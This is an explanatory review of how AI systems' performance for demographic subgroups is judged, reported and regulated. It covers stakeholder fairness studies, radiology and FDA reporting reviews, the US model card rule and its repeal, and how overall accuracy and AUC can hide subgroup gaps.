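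This result is strange because the system that gives both races the higher accuracy is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants judged each final system by how far its accuracies had moved from the preliminary ones. Participants may also have taken the preliminary gap as a sign that cancer is harder to detect in Race B, in which case a gap in the final system wouldn't seem unjust.

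The answers about training data give some support to the second explanation. When the group with lower accuracy also had less data, the ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When that group had more data, participants rated the unequal system significantly higher in three of four comparisons. They were more willing to accept a gap when they couldn't blame it on the hospital collecting too little data on that group. Statisticians also argue that some gaps arise from real differences between groups, such as unequal base rates, rather than from a flaw in the system.

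Participants gave similar fairness ratings whether the preliminary models were 95% and 85% accurate or 75% and 65% accurate, even though the second pair made far more mistakes about both races.

People respond to subgroup figures, but the figures don't always make them prefer equality. The strength of their response is less clear, because Tong and colleagues mostly discuss which differences were statistically significant and say little about their size. They also analysed the ratings with a test meant for separate groups of people, although every participant rated every system.

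The participants were not typical of the public or of buyers. Tong and colleagues recruited them mainly through university mailing lists and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 rated their own knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded another 109 for reasons such as rushing or answering repeated questions inconsistently. This probably made the remaining answers more careful but less representative.

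The questions described each system as one that "accurately identifies cancer" a certain percentage of the time, which participants could take to mean either overall accuracy or sensitivity. Tong and colleagues chose accuracy because they thought base rates would confuse people without technical training. As a result, nobody could tell whether the ten-point gap consisted of missed cancers or false alarms, and many people would probably find missed cancers much harder to accept.

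### When equality costs accuracy

Participants shown a preliminary gap disliked the system that equalized accuracy at the average, which lowered accuracy by five points for Race A and raised it by five for Race B. Interviews about child welfare help explain why people resist such a trade even when they favour equality in principle.

Since 2016, staff at a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) showed a similar tool, running on synthetic data, to four parents and eight social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers. Participants could compare individual cases and look up the tool's performance for any group they chose. For each of five traits, including the family's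 race and the child's age, the researchers asked whether a fair tool had to meet each of three criteria.

The most popular criterion was equalised odds (equal false positive and false negative rates across groups), which participants supported in 67% of their answers. They supported flagging an equal share of each group as high risk in 43%, and leaving the trait out of the model in 42%. This suggests that people care about subgroup performance and prefer equal error rates to equal outcomes.

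But many participants would not give up overall accuracy to get equal error rates. If a tool works better for one group than another, developers can equalise the error rates by making it worse for the first group. Most participants disliked this idea, though one parent was willing to accept the loss. One social worker rejected equalised odds for this reason, saying "I wouldn't want to lower the accuracy of a group." Another participant supported equalised odds for all five traits but still didn't think accuracy should be lowered.

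One participant said that if accuracy had to differ between groups, it should be higher for larger ones, so that the tool would help as many children as possible. This is close to the argument for overall accuracy as a measure of fairness. But the same participant wanted higher accuracy for whichever group suffered the most abuse, and overall accuracy gives no extra weight to the children at greatest risk.

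The social worker who rejected equalised odds still wanted the subgroup figures, to find out where the tool was less accurate and why. A respondent can think that a gap is no reason to reject a system, or to make it worse for anybody, and still want the developers to measure it.

The study had only 12 participants, so the 67% is eight people who said yes for all five traits, while the other four said no. They also understood the question differently. Some thought Cheng and colleagues were asking whether equal error rates would be enough to make a tool fair, some whether a fair tool needed them, and others whether developers should have to enforce them. Several of those who said no objected to enforcement, and might have welcomed equal error rates in a tool that nobody had adjusted.

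### Borrowers choose a measure

Equalised odds did much worse in a study of credit scoring, where people had more measures to choose from. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, explained eight fairness measures to 18 people with no background in AI and asked each to rank their top three. Only one person ranked equalised odds first, although half had it in their top three. Demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates and is the measure researchers use most, was nobody's first choice.

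Three other measures took nearly all the first places. Seven participants chose conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as having similar jobs and credit histories. Six chose counterfactual fairness, under which a person's result should stay the same if only their sex, age or another protected trait were different. Five chose consistency, which requires similar people to get similar results. (Two participants couldn't decide between the last two, so Luo and colleagues counted them under both.)

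None of these three measures depends on whether the predictions were correct, so a table of accuracy or error rates by group would have left out what 16 of the 18 participants cared about most. People who worry about an AI system's fairness to groups may find accuracy figures broken down by group almost as unhelpful as the overall figure.

Most participants wanted a finer breakdown than sex or age alone. Thirteen preferred to compare subgroups defined by several traits together, and four preferred to look at one trait at a time. One of the four said that an evaluator interested in equality between men and women should look only at sex, without letting other factors interfere.

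Luo and colleagues also asked participants how large a gap could be before they would consider the model unfair. For groups defined by one trait, the answers ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points and averaged about 9. Fifteen of the 18 participants would have accepted a gap of 4 points, but only four would have accepted 12. For subgroups that combined several traits, participants accepted an average of 13 points, and one explained that considering more factors called for more leeway. None of the other studies comes as close to showing how large a gap would change someone's verdict on a system. However, each participant had a preferred measure in mind, so a gap of 9 points may refer to approval rates for one and error rates for another.

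The participants then met in teams to agree on a measure. One team split its vote evenly between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness, and decided to use the first for everyone and the second if somebody complained. In another team, each person explained their top three measures and nobody changed their mind. They then tried a vote, which failed because they had agreed to accept only unanimous decisions. A purchasing committee that receives detailed subgroup results may also fail to agree.

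People from different professions can also disagree about fairness. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier study of lending in which data scientists preferred to compare groups, while lending specialists cared mainly about treating individuals alike.

### From answers to purchases

The participants in these three studies weren't buying anything. Someone who rates an unequal cancer detector as fair might still buy the equal one because it finds more cancers. Someone who supports equal error rates in an interview might drop that demand after learning that the fairer product costs twice as much. People also tend to give answers that make them look good, and few would tell a researcher that they don't mind if a child abuse tool works badly for one race.

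Luo and colleagues raise a different concern about experiments in which researchers infer people's idea of fairness from their choices between models. These experiments are easy to take part in because participants don't have to understand a formula. But if participants don't know which measures the options represent, their choices may not reflect what they believe.

A study of purchasing should measure the choices people make. In a conjoint experiment, a researcher shows people pairs of products that differ in several features and works out from their choices how much each feature matters to them. Hospital managers might choose between a tool with 92% accuracy, a 10-point subgroup gap and a low price, and another with 90% accuracy, a 2-point gap and a higher price. After enough such choices, the researcher could estimate how many points of accuracy the managers would give up to shrink the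 gap by one point. Hiding the subgroup figures from half of the managers would show whether seeing them changes the choice. Tong, Cheng and Luo and their colleagues ran neither kind of experiment, and they didn't test how much a high accuracy figure by itself makes people trust a system.

The hospital survey covers organisations that use AI, but it doesn't show whether evaluations affect their decisions. AHA asks what share of models a hospital has evaluated, not whether it did so before signing the contract or whether it ever rejected or changed a model because of the result. A hospital that found a large gap and went ahead with the model would give the same answer as one that cancelled its order.

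## Reviews of published documents: how often subgroup results are reported

Before a hospital signs a contract for an AI system, it usually relies on what others have published about it, such as journal articles, manufacturers' instructions and regulators' summaries. Several research teams have counted how often these documents give results by subgroup, and most don't. Unlike surveys, these counts don't require anyone to remember or guess whether a check took place, but they can't show why a result is missing.

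### Studies of radiology products

In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) collected 545 peer-reviewed studies that tested 252 products on medical images. They checked whether the studies reported the number of patients of each sex, age group, and race or ethnicity, and the product's performance on each group.

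| | Gave the size of each group | Gave results for each group | Gave both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 366 | 62 | 59 |
| Age | 79 | 67 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 | 9 | 8 |
| Any of the three | 392 | 83 | 77 |

The last column is the useful one, because a sensitivity of 90% means little if it might come from ten patients. By that standard, 14% of the studies gave usable subgroup results, and 1.5% gave them by race or ethnicity. (The figures for sex are slightly better than they look, since 92 of the 545 studies concerned organs such as the prostate, where a comparison between men and women doesn't apply.)

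In interviews, developers often blamed a lack of demographic data. That may well explain the figures for race, which most of these studies didn't record in any usable form, but not the figures for sex, because in 307 studies the researchers knew how many men and women they had tested and still gave no separate results for them. Similarly, 60 of 68 heart imaging studies described their patients by group, but only 7 gave separate results. Some of these researchers may have had too few ill patients for a useful comparison, which Walston and colleagues suspect was true of 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets they examined.

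For a buyer, the problem is worse than the 14% figure suggests, because only 52 products had usable results and the other 200 had none in any study. More than half of all the products had been tested in only one study. By contrast, researchers had tested Lunit Insight CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays, in 34 studies, 16 of which gave subgroup results.

The odds that a study included subgroup results rose by an estimated 4% a year, but the increase was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a yearly fall of 4% to a yearly rise of 13%. Over ten years, that would mean anything from a one-third drop in the odds to more than a tripling. By contrast, the odds that a study gave the size of any demographic group among its patients rose by about 6.5% a year, and that increase was significant.

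Walston and colleagues also checked whether studies funded by a manufacturer were less likely to report subgroup results, as would be expected if companies were suppressing unflattering ones. Sponsored studies had almost the same odds of including subgroup results as other studies, although the confidence interval runs from half the odds to nearly twice. Studies whose authors had ties to the manufacturer, such as a job or shares, had somewhat lower odds, but chance could account for that.

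Pressure from investors and customers can't fully explain why subgroup results are missing. In 276 studies, the researchers had no evident tie to the manufacturer, and so no product to sell to an investor who wanted a figure above 90%. Even if all 83 studies with subgroup results had come from this group, 70% of the independent studies would still have left them out.

Walston and colleagues suggest more ordinary causes. Authors leave out demographic details that seem irrelevant to their hypothesis, patients may decline to disclose them, and leading journals have little interest in tests of existing products. Most of the studies also set out to measure overall performance. This is some evidence that focusing on overall figures leads to less reporting of subgroup results, though because of researchers' habits rather than buyers' demands. One author searched for and selected the studies alone,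 so the review may have missed or misclassified some. It covers only radiology articles available by November 2024.

### What regulators make public

Japanese law requires manufacturers to supply a package insert with essential information about each medical device. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the inserts for all 20 AI radiology products that Japan's regulator had approved by the end of 2024. None gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Sixteen gave the number of cases but no demographic information. The insert for a program that checks fetal hearts gave the patients' age as "fetus", and the other three named the country the cases came from.

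The manufacturers had broken down their results in other ways. Three gave separate figures for different brands of scanner. One program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% with 2.0 false alarms per patient on GE scanners, compared with 69% and 1.3 on Canon scanners.

Twelve of the products were also tested by having doctors read images with and without the AI, and most of those inserts split the results by the doctors' experience or specialty. With a program that looks for scarring of the lungs, the doctors' AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.85. Nearly all of the improvement came from non-specialists. Specialists' AUC went from 0.892 to 0.897, which could easily be chance, so the overall figure overstates the likely benefit to a hospital where specialists read every X-ray. Manufacturers evidently find it useful to report results by subgroup when the groups are doctors or machines.

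Some of the tests were too small to give useful results for groups of patients; one program was tested on 36 cases and another on 50 images. Manufacturers may have published subgroup results for other programs elsewhere, since Kikuchi and colleagues read only the inserts and not the regulator's review reports or journal articles. Four of the researchers also worked on the larger radiology review, so the two reviews aren't fully independent.

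American regulators publish more documents, but these have similar gaps. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023 in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They found demographic characteristics for 31 devices (4.5%) and some assessment of bias for 60 (8.7%). Of those 60 assessments, 49 covered sex and 37 covered age.

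The manufacturers published limited information about overall performance as well as about subgroups. Fewer than half of the 691 devices had a reported sample size, and the median reported size was 300, so readers would often have struggled to interpret an overall accuracy figure.

Summaries for more recent devices seem to report demographics more often. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 168 devices from 2024, and 77 of their summaries, or 46%, gave the sex or the race and ethnicity of the people tested. The figure for race or ethnicity alone was 15.5%, which is probably a fairer comparison with the 4.5% from Lin and colleagues. They sorted all 31 of their devices by the share of participants from racial or ethnic minorities, which suggests that they counted only devices with information on race.

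That is still an improvement in describing who took part, but a summary can state that half of the patients were women without giving the device's sensitivity for women. The published radiology studies have likewise made clearer progress in describing patients than in reporting results by subgroup.

### Research papers and language models

Outside medicine, reviewers have mostly studied academic papers. Hutchinson and colleagues examined papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language processing. They found that researchers relied on a few evaluation methods and neglected many other properties of their models.

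*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) analysed 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, the most recent from 2019. Researchers most often justified their work by its performance and by how well it generalised to new data. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. These findings give some idea of where current reporting habits came from, though a field that values performance could in principle value it for every group. The study examined what researchers valued, so it doesn't give the share of papers with subgroup results.

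Developers of large language models publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's 2024 card for GPT-4o included separate results for English and five African languages, and a comparison of how well the model answered speakers with different accents. Language is probably the easiest subgroup for these companies to test, because they can translate the questions and don't need to know anything about their users. Comparing how well a chatbot serves older and younger people would require finding people in both age groups and judging their conversations with it.

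### What a missing result can mean

None of these reviews can distinguish companies that never tested their products on women from companies that did but kept the results private, and both kinds exist. Some of the start-ups that Winecoff and Watkins studied worked on subgroup performance but had little reason to publish the evidence. A review of journal articles will also miss any bias check that a hospital keeps internal.

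Regulators may also have seen more subgroup results than the public has. Walston and colleagues point out that current rules don't require manufacturers to publish the evidence they submit for approval. The FDA or its Japanese counterpart could resolve part of the uncertainty by counting the subgroup analyses in applications it already holds.

A missing result isn't evidence of a gap either. A product with no published figures for women may work equally well for them. The overall figure can't show whether it does, because performance can be much lower in a small group without changing the overall figure much. The 77 usable studies may also make the market as a whole look fairer than it is, because a company has more reason to publicise a comparison that finds no gap than one that finds a large gap. Walston and colleagues found no sign that sponsorship affected whether studies included subgroup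 results, but they didn't compare the size of the gaps.

### What European and American regulators ask for

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system, such as one used to screen job applicants, to state its level of accuracy and the measures used. The instructions must describe the system's performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate", which gives providers some room to argue that subgroup results aren't needed. This information goes to the organisations that use the system, so it won't necessarily reach the public or researchers. *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

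In January 2025, the US FDA issued non-binding draft guidance advising manufacturers to analyse how their AI devices perform for different demographic subgroups. According to Walston and colleagues, FDA approval and the European CE mark show only that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups. Kikuchi and colleagues contrast the FDA, which has at least published principles on transparency, with Japan's authorities, who they think have prioritised fast approval over public disclosure.

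### The American model card

American rules were much more specific for certified records software, which hospitals need to take part in some Medicare programmes. From January 2025, developers whose certified software came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to supply a "model card" with 31 pieces of information about the tool. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which analysed the hospital survey under the name ASTP, wrote the requirement.

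According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), developers had to describe how well the training data represented people of different races, sexes, ages and other traits, and explain what they had done to make the tool fair. They also had to report measures of its validity and fairness on test data from the same source as the training data. This is close to what someone evaluating subgroup performance would ask for.

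However, the regulation doesn't specify a fairness measure, so one developer could compare false positive rates across groups while another compared the share of patients flagged. The hospital's buyers couldn't have ranked the two products on fairness. Developers could also state that results on data from elsewhere were not available, although a hospital in another city would probably find those the most useful. They had to show the card only to a limited set of users, so researchers can't easily count how many cards contained usable subgroup results.

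In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would abolish the model card along with more than half of its other certification requirements. The final rule still abolishes the model card. It removes fewer requirements overall, 14 of 60 instead of the proposed 34, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice to Congress from the Government Accountability Office.

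ONC argued that the cards cost money and nobody used them. It said in the proposal that most clinicians lacked the time and technical background to use them, and that there was no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator having opened one. Healthcare Dive quotes the proposal as adding that ONC had no public evidence of the cards leading anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. Developers of certified software also complained that other technology companies could sell similar AI to hospitals without a card. ONC expected that removing the burden would lead to more innovation. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC added in the final rule that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The government expects HTI-5, of which the model card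 is only one part, to save $1.55 billion.

Most of the public comments opposed the removal. In a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta answered each of ONC's reasons. Bonta had been investigating bias in health-care algorithms since 2022, and many hospitals had told investigators that they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were unbiased. The hospitals generally couldn't see how vendors had built their models, because the vendors treated this as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but didn't report checking whether that reduced bias.

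Bonta also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important, though people who join such a coalition are likely to hold that view. Bonta argued that ONC should improve the cards if clinicians found them hard to use. As for the unfairness to certified developers, nearly all American acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software, so a standard for that software affects the whole industry. The nondiscrimination rule also requires hospitals to identify tools that use traits such as race or sex, which is harder when vendors don't have to disclose that use.

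Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the card at the bedside, but argues that its main readers were the hospital's purchasing, safety and governance teams. That seems right, since a table of error rates by age is useful to a committee deciding whether to buy the tool but not to a doctor on a night shift. The FDA doesn't review many of the decision-support tools in records software, so referring the matter to the FDA leaves those tools covered only by the nondiscrimination rule.

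Both sides had very little evidence about what the cards had done. Developers had been under the duty for less than a year when ONC proposed to abolish it. Hospitals don't have to announce that they rejected a tool after reading its card, so public examples would be scarce whether or not the cards worked. On the other side, Bonta shows that hospitals want more information from vendors, but gives no example of a hospital that changed a decision because of a model card. Hospitals had also begun to check more of their models for bias before the duty took effect, and those with the staff and data can do some of this work without a card.

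Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system may be able to insist on these terms, but small and rural hospitals, which were already less likely to test models on their own patients, will probably find it harder.

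## The arithmetic: how far subgroup performance can differ from the average

Most of the radiology studies report the size of at least one demographic group but no separate results for it. A reader can still calculate the lowest accuracy a subgroup could have from the system's overall accuracy and the subgroup's share of the test cases. This minimum is sometimes reassuringly high for a large subgroup, but it is often zero for a small one.

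### Overall accuracy as a weighted mean

If every test case belongs to exactly one subgroup, overall accuracy is the mean of the subgroup accuracies, weighted by each subgroup's share of the cases. With two groups:

overall accuracy = share of group 1 × accuracy for group 1 + share of group 2 × accuracy for group 2

Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026) call this the "accounting identity" in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*. They use it to study what can be learned about groups of voters from election totals, but it applies to any average. It holds exactly for any data because counting the correct answers group by group gives the same total as counting them all at once.

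Because overall accuracy weights each group by its size, a system that performs less evenly across groups can score higher than a more even one. Suppose a buyer compares models A and B on the same 1,000 people, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority group.

| | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 70% | 93.4% |
| Model B | 93% | 90% | 92.7% |

Model A makes 66 mistakes and model B makes 73, so A has higher overall accuracy. A makes 27 fewer mistakes than B about the majority and 20 more about the minority. Someone who counts every person equally has a reason to choose A, because it gets seven more people right. But A is wrong about three in ten members of the minority, compared with one in ten for B.

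The ranking also depends on who is in the test set. A is 3 points more accurate on the majority and B is 20 points more accurate on the minority, so the two models tie when the minority makes up 3/23 of the population, or about 13%. At a hospital where the minority is 20% of patients, B would lead by 92.4% to 90.8%. Some training experiments have also found models with the same overall accuracy but very different subgroup gaps.

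### The lowest possible figure

Take a system with an overall accuracy of 96%. It is wrong in 4% of all cases. The worst possibility for a subgroup is that every one of these mistakes concerns its members. If the subgroup makes up 20% of the cases, the system is then wrong about 4/20 of them, and its accuracy for the subgroup is 80%. In general:

lowest subgroup accuracy = 1 − (1 − overall accuracy) ÷ subgroup's share

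When the formula gives a negative number, the lowest possible accuracy is zero. Kuriwaki and McCartan trace bounds of this kind to work by Duncan and Davis in 1953.

The table shows the lowest possible accuracy for subgroups of different sizes.

| Overall accuracy | Subgroup is 50% of cases | 20% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 96% | 92% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 0% |
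| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

Overall accuracy limits the gap when the groups are large or the system is almost never wrong. If men and women each make up half of the cases and overall accuracy is 99%, the gap between them can't exceed two percentage points. But a system can be wrong about every member of a subgroup whose share of the cases is no larger than the system's error rate. Combining several traits, as in older women of one ethnicity, quickly produces subgroups that small.

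Walston and colleagues applied the formula to Lunit Insight CXR, the chest X-ray program with the most published studies. Its sensitivity averaged 84% across 27 studies, and women averaged 47% of the patients. By the formula, its sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of the patients in studies that recorded race, and for a group that small, sensitivity could be as low as zero.

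These figures need correcting because Walston and colleagues used each group's share of all patients. Sensitivity is an average over ill patients only, so the formula needs each group's share of ill patients. If women were 47% of all patients but only 30% of the ill ones, sensitivity for women could be as low as 47%, but if they were 60% of the ill, it couldn't be lower than 73%. The calculation can't be done for a study that reports how many men and women were tested but not how many of each were ill.

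A tool can also have high overall accuracy but low sensitivity in a subgroup. Even at 99% accuracy, a tool makes ten mistakes per 1,000 patients, enough to miss all ten ill minority patients in the test of the imaginary hospital tool.

The formula gives the lowest value possible for a subgroup, which isn't an estimate of the actual value. Lunit's sensitivity for women could be 66% only if the program found every ill man, and nobody has suggested that it does. Walston and colleagues present the figure as the edge of a possible range and don't dispute the studies' results. The hospital tool's accuracy for the minority could have been as low as 80% but was 94%, and its sensitivity for them could have been zero but was 20%. A buyer who saw only the overall figures couldn't have known that accuracy for the minority was far above its lowest possible value and sensitivity fairly close to it.

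### Narrowing the range

A developer who has the result for each case can estimate a more realistic worst case. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, estimate a model's average error for each combination of chosen traits, such as age and race. They then average these estimates over the worst-served 5% of the population, or whatever share the developer chooses. No subgroup at least this large that differs from the rest only in the chosen traits can have a higher average error.

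The method gives the same answer as the simple formula if an evaluator can define a subgroup by anything, including whether the model was right about its members. The worst subgroup then contains as many mistakes as will fit. Ordinary traits don't separate mistakes from correct answers as completely, so the worst subgroup usually does better than the formula's result. Li and colleagues also look for the smallest subgroup size at which the worst performance is still acceptable. A developer could then state, for example, that the model works acceptably for every subgroup above 5% of the population.

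Li and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied considerably between groups defined by both age and race. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* applies a similar method to a medical model with 91 features, plotting the model's AUC on the worst-performing part of the test data against the size of that part.

Buyers rarely have results for individual cases, but they may have overall figures from several hospitals. Suppose a tool is 94% accurate at a hospital where 10% of patients belong to a minority, and 86% accurate at another where 50% do. If the tool's accuracy for each group is the same at both hospitals, solving two equations gives 96% for the majority and 76% for the minority. But if the second hospital has older scanners, the tool may be less accurate for everyone there, and the 20-point gap may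 not exist.

Kuriwaki and McCartan describe a well-known failure of this kind of inference. George Wallace, who ran for president in 1968 on a segregationist platform, won more votes in North Carolina counties with larger Black populations. Someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that Black voters favoured him. In a survey, only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states said they had voted for him. His support came from white voters, and was stronger among those who lived in counties with many Black residents.

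Statisticians can adjust for such differences between places if they have measured the right ones. Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on data where the true answer was known, and all tended to overstate how differently racial groups voted. A buyer who estimates a subgroup gap from hospital totals might exaggerate it in the same way.

### Simpson's paradox

A system can be more accurate than another for every subgroup and still have lower overall accuracy if their test populations contain different proportions of each subgroup.

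| | Majority | Minority | Test population | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 95% | 70% | 90% majority, 10% minority | 92.5% |
| System Y | 96% | 75% | 50% majority, 50% minority | 85.5% |

System Y is more accurate than System X by one point for the majority and five points for the minority, but its overall accuracy is seven points lower because its developer tested it on five times as many minority cases, which are harder for both systems. On X's test population, Y would have scored 93.9%. A founder who trains and tests on varied data, like the one whose figures damaged his company's credibility, could have a system like Y.

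This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early Covid-19 data. The death rate among confirmed cases was higher in Italy than in China, yet within every age group it was higher in China. Italy's cases were older on average.

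The reversal can't happen when each subgroup makes up the same share of both test sets, as it does when both systems are tested on the same cases. The overall figures are then weighted means with the same weights, so a system that does better in every subgroup also does better overall. A reversal is also impossible, whatever the mix of subgroups in each test set, if one system does better for its worst subgroup than the other does for its best. System Y doesn't meet this condition, because its 75% for the minority is below X's 95% for the majority.

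The ranking of models A and B from the earlier example reversed when the population changed, but neither model was better for both groups, so they don't illustrate the paradox. Choosing between them requires a judgement about whose errors matter more. No such judgement is needed for X and Y, because Y's lower overall accuracy comes entirely from the choice of test cases.

Buyers can correct for this if both developers publish subgroup accuracies. Buyers can then weight each accuracy by that group's share of their own population. At a hospital where 20% of patients belong to the minority, X would score 90% and Y 91.8%, if each system works as well for each group there as it did in its test.

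The paradox is probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites simulations in which full reversals occurred in less than 3% of randomly generated tables. But companies don't choose their test populations at random, and a comparison can mislead without a full reversal. If Y had been better for the minority and only equal for the majority, X would still have looked much better than it was.

### Why AUC behaves differently

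Overall AUC can lie far outside the range of the subgroups' AUCs because it isn't a weighted mean of them. Accuracy is calculated from individual examples, which an evaluator can sort into subgroups, but AUC is calculated from pairs of one positive and one negative example, which may come from different subgroups. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) expresses overall AUC as a weighted mean of the AUCs for every combination of the positive example's subgroup and the negative example's subgroup. With two subgroups there are four combinations, two within the same subgroup and two across subgroups.

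In a hypothetical example, 90 of 100 patients at a specialist clinic are ill, compared with 10 of 100 at a walk-in clinic. Two tools score these patients. The first uses only the clinic, giving every patient at the specialist clinic the same high score and every patient at the walk-in clinic the same low score. The second ranks the patients within each clinic perfectly, but gives everyone at the walk-in clinic a higher score than anyone at the specialist clinic. AUC counts a tie as half a correct ranking.

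| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Clinic-only tool | Perfect within each clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Specialist | 900 | Tied | Right |
| Walk-in | Walk-in | 900 | Tied | Right |
| Specialist | Walk-in | 8,100 | Right | Wrong |
| Walk-in | Specialist | 100 | Wrong | Right |
| **Overall AUC** | | 10,000 | **0.90** | **0.19** |

The clinic-only tool has an overall AUC of 0.90 but an AUC of 0.5 within each clinic, no better than a coin toss. It would not help a doctor at either clinic decide which of that clinic's patients to examine. The second tool has an AUC of 1 within each clinic, but its overall AUC is far worse than chance.

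The second tool's result is low because the base rates are so different. If the two clinics had the same number of patients and equal base rates, half of all pairs would combine patients from different clinics. A tool that ranked patients perfectly within each clinic but scored everyone in one clinic above everyone in the other would then get three-quarters of all pairs right, for an overall AUC of 0.75. The low overall figure would be a useful warning to anyone planning to use one threshold for both clinics, though with a separate threshold for each, the tool would make no mistakes.

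So even on a single test set, a reversal that is impossible for accuracy can occur with AUC. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix* (2026) makes the general point that a higher AUC in each of two groups doesn't guarantee a higher AUC for the two combined.

Researchers have found something close to the clinic-only tool in a real test. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a model on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The model had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Ranking the images only by hospital gave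 an AUC of 0.861.

The model could probably identify the hospital an image came from, since a similar network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two. They also built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but varied how much the rate differed between the hospitals. A model trained with one hospital's rate at ten times the other's did better on new images from the same mixture than a model trained on equal rates, but it had no advantage on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Knowing the hospital does help predict a patient's risk, but an AUC of 0.931 greatly overstates how well the model would help a doctor at either hospital tell patients with pneumonia from those without it.

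The same problem arises when researchers try to predict whether a language model's answer will be correct. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), a predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at that question the same score, so its AUC among those attempts must be exactly 0.5. If researchers collect only one attempt per question, the overall AUC compares only attempts at different questions, and a high value may show only that the predictor separates hard questions from easy ones.

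### Comparing AUC between groups

Separate AUCs for each group avoid this problem, but they leave out every comparison between members of different groups. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict violent reoffending, using data on American defendants who had been scored with the COMPAS risk tool. The AUC was 0.737 for Black defendants and 0.701 for white defendants, so the model seemed to work slightly better for Black defendants.

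The model performed less evenly on pairs of defendants of different races. When Kallus and Zhou compared a white defendant who had not reoffended with a Black defendant who had, the model correctly ranked the white defendant as safer 81% of the time. When they compared a Black defendant who had not reoffended with a white defendant who had, it was right only 60% of the time. The company behind COMPAS had defended its scores by citing similar AUCs within each race. Those figures don't show whether Black defendants are more likely than white defendants to be wrongly ranked as riskier than someone of the other race.

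A shared threshold creates the same difficulty. Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, studied programs that learn what healthy chest X-rays look like and flag unusual ones. Such a program may give higher scores to all members of a group, healthy or ill, if the group was scarce in its training data. The group's AUC could still be excellent, but at any threshold applied to everyone, more of the group's healthy members would get a false alarm. Meissen and colleagues therefore propose a modified AUC, which at each threshold takes sensitivity from the whole population and the false positive rate from the subgroup alone.

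*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) suggests comparing groups at the threshold people will use to make decisions. If a court detains everyone with a score above 7, an evaluator can compare the groups' error rates at that threshold. This is simpler than a modified AUC and easier to explain to a buyer, but it works only after somebody has chosen the threshold.

### Average precision

Researchers often recommend average precision, also known as the area under the precision-recall curve, in place of AUC when a condition is rare. To calculate it, an evaluator ranks people from highest score to lowest, finds the share of true cases among everyone ranked at or above each true case, and averages those shares. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers claiming that average precision is better than AUC for rare conditions.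 Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim.

Average precision is usually lower than AUC when a condition is rare. According to Van Calster and colleagues, this is because the two measure different things, not because AUC overstates performance. McDermott and colleagues show that correcting any pair of neighbours in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount, but raises average precision more when the pair is near the top of the ranking.

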